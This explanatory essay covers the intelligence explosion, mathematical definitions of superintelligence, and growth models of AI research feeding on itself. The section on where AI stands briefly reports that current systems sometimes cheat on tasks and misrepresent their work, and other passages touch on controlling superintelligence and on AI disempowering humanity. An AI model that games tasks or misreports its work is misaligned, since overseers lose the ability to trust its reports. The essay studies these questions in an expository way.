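# Intelligence explosion and the transformation of economic and political systems after superintelligence

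## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might it change how societies are run?

An intelligence explosion is a steep acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, so progress would speed up with each round. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Nobody has seen one happen. Most writers imagine an intelligence explosion ending in superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every cognitive task.

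The idea matters outside computer science because much of society depends on human work being worth paying for. Most households live on wages. Governments tax those wages, and they staff their offices and armies with people who can strike or refuse orders. If machines did all this work better and more cheaply, it is unclear who would have an income, who would own the machines, or why rulers would need to listen to anyone.

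### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people usually cut this condition when they quote the passage.

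This three-sentence argument makes assumptions that are easy to miss. By definition, the machine designs better than people do, but the definition doesn't specify how much better its successor will be or how long the design will take. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists the argument's premises to see which of them an opponent has to deny. The crucial assumption, in his view, is the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

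Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times as capable after 49 generations. But Chalmers states the objection that a 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case there would be no explosion, because the gains would total about 21% however many generations followed. Chalmers also allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop. He adds that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, extends to other abilities only to the extent that they are correlated with it.

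Good was treating such machines as a political matter three years before his famous 1965 paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that the machines would design robots that would cause unemployment. He thought the machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions, and would have to in order to make up for the problems their existence caused. He wanted there to be only one machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two might decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which could lead to world government. He guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978.

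Later writers kept the same mechanism but changed the emphasis. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030, with automation taking over higher and higher levels of work before then. Chalmers gave the argument a careful philosophical treatment. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and Brundage (2015), reviewing it, judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Good's predicted dates have proved too early, but the argument does not depend on them.

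### From better machines to different governments

Getting from Good's machine to a new form of government takes several more steps. Put in order, the chain runs like this:

1. AI comes to outperform people in practically every cognitive task, AI research included.
2. Progress accelerates, because AI systems now do the research that improves AI.
3. Human work loses most of its market value, because employers can get the same result from machines for less.
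4. Ownership and government change, because income comes from owning machines and rulers no longer depend on the people they rule.

Few writers defend the whole chain of argument. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, two researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, did so in *The Age of Superintelligence* (2024), which argues from a formal definition of superintelligence to the collapse of capitalism. They expect capitalism to be replaced by "broken communism", a two-class order in which the holders of superintelligence set the rules for everyone else.

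Each step can fail on its own. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, as Chan and colleagues concede, if experiments, supply chains and regulation remain slow. People may keep paying for some work because a person does it. Ishizaki and Sugiyama themselves remark that nobody values a car that covers 100 metres in nine seconds above Usain Bolt. A country could also tax the owners of the machines, or distribute ownership more widely, and keep its elections.

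Wages might fall just as far if AI overtook people over fifty years, but a faster change would leave less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a thought experiment that compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project then takes about three months from its launch to Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. At that rate, a parliament elected for four years would see forty years' worth of new technology in a single term.

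Earlier automation, such as looms and tractors, left most governments standing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives several reasons AI could differ: it automates cognitive tasks, it scales globally, it serves almost any purpose, and it matters to national security. He also thinks it could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Chan and colleagues add that courts, rival parties and rival states can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A government that has automated its key functions also needs fewer people's cooperation, and so does anyone trying to seize that government.

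Nearly every version of the chain assumes safe management, meaning that superintelligence arises and stays under its creators' control. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state this assumption explicitly and set aside all scenarios in which control fails. Economists tend to make it implicitly when they treat AI as property that earns its owner an income, since a machine beyond anyone's control would not do so. The assumption is a large one, and Vinge, for one, thought confining such machines was impractical in principle. By "safe," Ishizaki and Sugiyama mean only safe for the creators, and in their account everyone else loses their freedom.

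### Wages, capital and who gets what

Capital is what people build or buy to produce something else, such as a bakery's ovens or a delivery firm's vans. Labour is the work people do for pay. Owners of capital receive profit, rent or interest, and workers receive wages.

Economists usually explain wages by marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. Suppose a bakery with three bakers hires a fourth and sells $200 more bread a day, after paying for the extra flour. The fourth baker's marginal product is $200 a day. The owner would lose money by paying more than that, and competition between bakeries for workers pushes pay up towards it. Actual wages differ from marginal product because some employers face little competition and some workers have strong unions, but most economic models of AI and wages start from it. Because a wage depends on what one more worker adds, it can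 collapse even if the work remains just as useful. If a machine kneads dough for $20 a day, nobody will pay a person $200 to knead it, however much people want bread.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners. For much of the twentieth century, the labour share in rich countries was about two thirds. It stayed near that level while the stock of machinery grew enormously, so more machines do not automatically reduce workers' share.

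As capital accumulates, its share of income can rise or fall, depending on whether capital and labour are substitutes or complements. Suppose a delivery firm earns $2,000 a day, of which $1,300 goes to the drivers and $700 to the owners of the vans. If every van needs a driver, buying many more vans barely increases deliveries. The extra vans stand idle, the rent on a van drops, and firms bid against each other for drivers. Capital and labour are complements here because capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates.

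Now suppose the new vans drive themselves. Twenty of them, each earning $100 a day, bring in another $2,000, all of which goes to their owners. The drivers still get their $1,300, but that is now 32.5% of the firm's income instead of 65%. Capital's share has risen as the amount of capital has grown, so capital and labour are substitutes (in economists' terms, the "elasticity of substitution" between them is above one). The drivers' wages will fall only if driverless vans become cheap enough to undercut them. Public debate often confuses the prediction that labour's share will fall with the prediction that wages will fall.

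Compute is the stock of chips and data centres, measured by the calculations it can perform, and it is the kind of capital that matters most for AI. Anyone who gets a chatbot to draft a letter is renting a few seconds of it. Unlike a van, which can only deliver, the same chips can draft letters in the morning and check tax returns in the afternoon. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, using a finite amount of compute. Once AGI exists, the price of that compute limits what people can charge, so a translator cannot ask $300 for a job that $3 of compute does equally well.

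Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most of the capital, most people live by selling their labour, and markets set most prices. An economy run by superintelligence might keep private owners and markets but not wage labour, and whether to still call that capitalism is partly a question of definition. A political regime is the set of written and unwritten rules that determine who holds power, how they can lose it, and what they may do to everyone else. The regime changes if a coup abolishes elections, for example, but not if an election replaces the prime minister.

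### Where AI stands, and how much anyone knows

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a large part of the work of building AI, according to company figures collected by Chan and colleagues. At Anthropic, one of the leading developers, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. But they sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting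 close. This evidence covers only the early steps toward an intelligence explosion. There is no evidence from an economy in which human work has lost its value, because no such economy has existed.

The literature therefore mixes theorems, estimates and speculation, and it helps to know which of these a given claim is. A theorem follows with certainty from its model's assumptions, so the only open question is whether those assumptions fit the world. For example, the standard model uses *r*, the returns to research effort, for the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research, progress in the model accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

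Whether *r* is above 1 has to be estimated from data. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Those estimates rest on limited historical data and could change with better data. Broken communism, by contrast, is speculation, with neither a proof nor a measurement behind it. Ishizaki and Sugiyama accept that their approach may look like a speculative position paper. Speculation can still be worth reading, as Good's was, but it gives no basis for assigning a probability to the outcome.

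Many of the most striking claims combine these. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with *r* at the estimated values, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The arithmetic comes from the model and *r* comes from the data, but the forecast holds only if *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. Ishizaki and Sugiyama also begin with a formula, which compares the test scores of machines and people and has no term for owners, laws or armies. The two-class society comes from their further assumptions about how the owners would behave.

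## How is superintelligence defined mathematically, and what follows from the definitions?

Whether superintelligence would put people out of work depends partly on how it is defined. Under several definitions, a machine that beats everyone at every test is superintelligent even if it costs more to run than a person costs to hire, and most employers would have no reason to use a machine that expensive.

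The best-known definition is verbal. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as "any intellect" whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how the machine works or whether it is conscious. Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, but the term on its own refers to the broad kind.

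"Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" require judgement, because the definition doesn't specify how large a margin is great or who picks the domains. Mathematical definitions must specify such details, and they do so in very different ways.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They boiled these down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The same year, Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned the sentence into a formula:

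Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program can follow such a rule, and so can a person.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a job. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
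- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will eventually notice this and change its guess.

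The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

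Suppose there were just two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 10. An agent that performs perfectly in the first and fails completely in the second scores 2^(−3), or 0.125. An agent with the reverse results scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001, so skill in the simpler environment counts 128 times as much.

The formula ranks broad ability above excellence at a single task. Deep Blue collects a high reward in chess, but chess carries a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter show that a simple learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, scores higher than Deep Blue.

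*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises these weights because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, which is too short to describe tax law, for example. A machine could therefore become far better at most paid work while its score barely changed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that K depends on which idealised computer runs the programs, so a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. They also concede that no algorithm can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly either.

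Universal intelligence is a scale with no set threshold for superintelligence. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would fall on the scale, and suspected that some learning algorithms might not score far below them.

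Both men later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) with other Google DeepMind researchers. The paper roughly defines both AGI and superintelligence. An AGI performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. The benchmark is an imaginary group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

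The definition specifies the year 2010 because people can do more as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent once help from a large group of people no longer improves its performance. They reject this definition, partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results that people want. Yet it is the closest to the economic concept of marginal product, since it measures what human work adds.

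### A model for every test

Ishizaki and Sugiyama use a much shorter formula:

∀Γ ∃M: Γ_M ≥ Γ_H

Here Γ (gamma) is a cognitive test, M is an AI model, Γ_M is the model's score on the test and Γ_H is the human score. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". The condition is that for every cognitive test, some model scores at least as well as humans. It is also met if AI can build such a model within a finite time.

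The order of the two signs matters. Every house on a street has a key that opens it, but it doesn't follow that one key opens every house. Take these scores:

| | Chess | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80 | 80 |
| Model A | 95 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 90 |

The thesis holds for these two tests because model A beats people at chess and model B beats them at medicine, although neither model beats people at both. Bostrom's phrase "any intellect" refers to a single system, so his definition would exclude this pair.

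A simple switchboard that sends chess positions to A and patients to B makes the two into one system that wins at both, but only if someone has sorted the tasks in advance. Actual jobs mix different kinds of tasks, and a doctor has to notice when a problem is no longer medical. Legg and Hutter raised a similar objection to using IQ tests on computers, since a collection of special-purpose programs might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

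Ishizaki and Sugiyama address this with the finite-time clause. They require only an AI engineer that can produce a winning model whenever somebody invents a new test, not an all-purpose intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly defines its target as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

But requiring only that the time be finite is a very weak condition. A program could write out every possible program, shortest first, and try each one on the test for longer and longer. If any program can match the human score, this search will find it in finite time, given enough memory. The search needs no intelligence, and it would probably take billions of years. Read literally, then, the clause requires only that a model capable of matching the human score be possible. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by making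 short adaptation time the goal.

"At least as well" is also weaker than it sounds. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's written description is of a model whose score exceeds the human one, but their formula allows a tie. Some allowance for ties is sensible, because nobody can beat a person who already has full marks. But machines that tied with people on every test would satisfy the formula and still fall far short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". The formula also doesn't specify whether Γ_H belongs to an average person, the best person alive or a team.

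A more serious problem is that the tests are unrestricted. A test could give points for accurate answers about the world, but only to people born before 2000. Every machine would score zero on it and some people would score more, so the thesis is false. Ishizaki and Sugiyama come close to this problem when they discuss races between humans. They reply that a superintelligence could create a human clone who runs 100 metres in 9.5 seconds, but a clone would not help with this test because it would have been born too late.

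The obvious repair is to allow only tests whose results depend on the work and not on who did it. This makes the thesis coherent but excludes work that people value partly because of who does it. Audiences pay to hear a particular singer, and some patients want a human being to break bad news to them. The repaired thesis therefore can't establish that all human work loses its market value.

The definition also leaves out cost. Suppose a doctor charges $200 for a consultation and model B, which scores 90 to the doctor's 80, costs $800 a run. Some patients might pay four times as much for the better diagnosis, but an employer for whom 80 is good enough will keep the doctor. If every model costs four times a human's fee and the extra quality isn't worth the difference, the thesis is true but nobody is replaced. Ishizaki and Sugiyama evidently see this, because in discussing the labour market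 they add that replacement makes sense as long as AI's work costs no more than a human's. This condition is a second premise, which the definition does not support.

The formula also has no terms for speed or ownership. A model that takes a year to diagnose appendicitis still scores 90 unless the test has a time limit, and the formula would be equally true if one company owned every model or if every household had a copy.

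Ishizaki and Sugiyama could have included a term for resource use in their definition from the start. They report, citing Legg and Hutter's collection of 70-odd definitions, that the two found the scientific use of "intelligence" converging on "the ability to achieve goals per unit of resource". The collection doesn't support that claim. It lists three features that recur in the definitions, none of which concerns resources: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to different goals and environments. A few of the definitions do mention limited resources, including one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

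Legg and Hutter go further in *Universal Intelligence*, calling the addition of resource limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that there is no need to mention limits if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if they aren't, it would be odd to mark a machine down for using a lot of resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not, they argue, be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate and important goal of AI research.

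So the attribution is mistaken, and the formula leaves out the phrase that would have helped. Employers compare something close to scores per dollar, whereas the thesis uses scores alone.

### AGI as a finite cost

An economist's definition begins with cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter on the long-run economics of AGI, describes the amount of each kind of work that gets done as

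X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

where ω (omega) is a type of work, X(ω) is how much of it the economy completes, L(ω) is the human labour that goes into it and Q(ω) is the compute. The key term is α(ω) (alpha), the amount of compute needed to do what one person does in a given time. If α(ω) is infinite, no amount of compute will do the job. Restrepo's premise is that for every type of work, α(ω) becomes finite by some date and then settles at a value above zero. An economy in which this holds has AGI.

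Suppose that an hour of bookkeeping takes 2 units of compute and an hour of therapy takes 50. With 100 units, the economy can produce 50 hours of bookkeeping or 2 hours of therapy. It has AGI because each task takes a finite amount of compute, but it may well leave therapy to humans. Restrepo stresses this difference between what AGI makes feasible and what it makes worthwhile.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain may perform the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10^21. If α were as low as the brain's own usage, those computers could do the work of between 1,000 and 100,000 people, in a world of eight billion. Restrepo must therefore also assume that compute keeps growing without limit before drawing any conclusions about wages.

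Like the thesis of Ishizaki and Sugiyama, the premise lets a different system do each job. This matters little here, because the same chips can run all the systems and the equation already includes the compute they need. But the premise also shares the thesis's other weakness. Restrepo argues that enough compute would make up for a missing "human touch", since a machine therapist could be available at any hour, know the patient perfectly and never tire. On this view, the human touch makes α large but finite. If a client would refuse a machine however good it was, α is infinite and the premise fails.

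Restrepo's definition of AGI doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people. Restrepo reserves the term "super-intelligence" for an AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds human levels, and the chapter's results on wages don't depend on super-intelligence.

### Newer definitions, and one with prison sentences

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a definition meant for actual testing. It sorts tasks into families and compares one AI agent with teams of human experts, or with the best existing automated systems, under the same price caps. For each family it computes

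m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

where q_A is the agent's average quality, q_H is the experts' average and σ (sigma) is the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the difference. The agent passes a family if m reaches a set threshold, for instance 2. A superintelligence must pass every family and must also show that its self-improvement is speeding up.

This definition requires a single agent and limits the price, while Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formula does neither. But the agent's lead over experts only has to be statistically significant, not large. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so with enough tasks, an agent could qualify as superintelligent even if no customer could tell its work from that of a good human team. For example, if the difference between agent and experts typically varies by 10 points from task to task, the agent needs an average lead of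 4 points to pass with 25 tasks, but only 0.2 points with 10,000.

*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) defines superintelligence by how a system's internal activity is organised rather than by its performance. A system could meet this definition without doing any useful work, so the definition is of little use for answering questions about jobs or governments.

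Lawmakers need a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence in the United States, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, gives a two-part definition. The first part covers any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

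Accounts of the bill's definition differ. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the "match or exceed" version, as the summary does, while Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". An AI exactly as good as a typical person at most things would fall under "match or exceed" but not "exceeds". Genewein and colleagues would call such a system AGI, well short of their definition of superintelligence. Since current models are superhuman in many respects, as Genewein and colleagues note, a prosecutor might even argue that "a broad range" covers products already on sale.

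Like Ishizaki and Sugiyama's finite-time clause, "easily modified" includes systems that are one step away from superintelligence. "Easily" is vague, but it does set some limit. The half about disempowerment is the only definition here based on danger instead of skill, and it could cover a narrow system that was good at cyberattacks and little else.

The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so it may never come before a judge. Common Dreams reported that President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would from now on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In those documents, the term would include even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

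| Definition | Standard of comparison | Must one system do everything? | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Humans, by a great margin | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter | None; a scale with AIXI at the top | Yes | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Yes, though it may be millions of copies | No, but speed does |
| Ishizaki and Sugiyama | An unspecified human score | No | No |
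| Restrepo (AGI) | One person's output | No | Yes |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Expert teams or the best automated systems | Yes | Yes, through a price cap |
| Sanders and Casar | Human performance, or the power to disempower humanity | Yes | No |

### Putting numbers on intelligence

Arguments about an intelligence explosion describe how fast intelligence grows, as in Chalmers's example of machines that become 10% more capable with each generation, so they need a scale with meaningful numbers as well as a threshold for superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) identifies two obstacles to constructing such a scale. First, some researchers use "intelligence" to mean capability, while others, following the AI researcher François Chollet, mean capability per unit of input, such as data or compute. Second, even if everyone agreed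 on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart they are.

The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, as chess ratings show. In the standard model, each player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. Suppose a program's odds against a fixed opponent are even in the first year, then 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 in the next three. Its strength has grown exponentially, while its Elo rating has risen linearly, by 400 points a year.

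Chalmers's steady 10% has the same problem. If it means 10% more strength, each generation gains about 17 Elo points, so the same progress looks like an explosion when plotted as strength and a steady climb when plotted as a rating. Ord observes that papers contrasting "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may be comparing only different scales.

Some facts remain true after a change of scale. If strength went to infinity by a certain date, the Elo rating would too, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But when a program simply becomes reliable, one measure of its performance can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose a program fails at one task in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite if the failures stop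 altogether. The share of tasks done correctly goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and then to 100%.

Physicists met a similar problem with black holes. The equations of 1916 gave an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre. Ord suggests the same caution with popular measures of AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the hours a human professional would need. An infinite result would show that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR sets, but the system might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

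### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, had already asked whether intelligence can increase without limit. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, the most intelligent possible player would be one that never loses. A child can learn to play that well, and no amount of computing power would produce a better player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That search would take far too long in practice, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

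Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. Progress is then steady and ends at 1. On a second scale, a program with an original score of *I* scores 1/(1 − *I*). A program at 0.9 on the original scale scores 10 on the second, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as programs approach perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible here and doubts that the infinity on the second would mark a real explosion.

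Universal intelligence also has an upper limit, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. This limit does not conclusively rule out an intelligence explosion, although Hutter admits that it seems to at face value. A tiny difference in score might decide which agent prevails, as a split second can decide a race. The possibility of an explosion also depends on how far below the limit humans are. Humans surpass dogs in more than thinking speed, and dogs surpass worms, so Hutter sees no good reason to think the progression stops with humans, though he cannot rule out that they are already close to the best possible.

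Progress could also stop well short of any ultimate limit. Ord lists several possible stopping points, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the lack of training data for skills that nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues add that a machine can't speed up a physical experiment that it can't simulate. They find that known limits of this kind are little help in judging particular feats, such as curing ageing.

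Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. If two programs give the same answers but one gives them sooner, it is debatable whether the faster one is more intelligent. If intelligence has a ceiling, machines that reach it could differ only in how fast they work and how much information they have. Those differences might be enough to affect wages. A program no more intelligent than a good accountant, but able to finish a thousand tax returns in a morning, would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but could still take the accountant's clients.

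## Could AI progress feed on itself and explode?

When AI does AI research, better AI supplies more research, but each improvement uses up an idea and the next idea is harder to find. Economists have long studied these opposing effects in farming, medicine and computer hardware, and most recent work on an intelligence explosion uses their equations. This work usually tracks the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of compute can do, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence.

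### The standard model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the speed of technological progress. Applied to AI software, it reads:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work.
- Ȧ ("A dot") is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is.
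- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

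With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows. Chan and colleagues note that fields as different as agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers over time to keep up the same rate of progress.

Now let AI do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L becomes C × A, where C is the compute available to run them. The equation turns into:

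Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, the exponent 1+λ−β determines how A grows. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The infinity in the model shows only that the model must stop matching reality before that date, though it may match very well until shortly before.

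Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so the exponent is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β, while most empirical papers use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. In the example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Below, *r* always means the ratio.

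This is a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore treats the result as something like a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Even if AI became no smarter than human experts, it could do the work of a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person one working day. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

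### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea took effect immediately. In practice, developers have to test an idea, train a model with it and put that model to use. The time each cycle takes is the generation time, and Ord shows that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

Under Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. The first condition is needed because each generation adds only a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many generations, which must all fit into a finite period. The second is needed because even infinitely many generations achieve little if the gains shrink too fast, as in Chalmers's example of improvements that never total more than about 21%.

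Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so capability doesn't reach infinity by any date, even if every trip multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If they take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the total is about 1.64 years, and capability reaches infinity within that time even with a small fixed percentage gain on each trip.

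Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them take over the work of speeding them up. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, so computers become infinitely fast at the end of year four.

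If some step, such as manufacturing the new chips, keeps any doubling from taking less than three months, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. The first four doublings still finish after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year. By the end of year six, the computers are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start.

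Ord thinks a floor of some kind very likely. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the quickest loops leave the model itself unchanged, so their gains soon run out. An explosion might therefore go through these phases:

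1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate itself climbs.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

Progress could stall because of limits on chips or training data, because the system has grown too complex to improve, or because of limitations in the AI that started the process, so two explosions might end at different levels. A steady speed-up could also be dangerous without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

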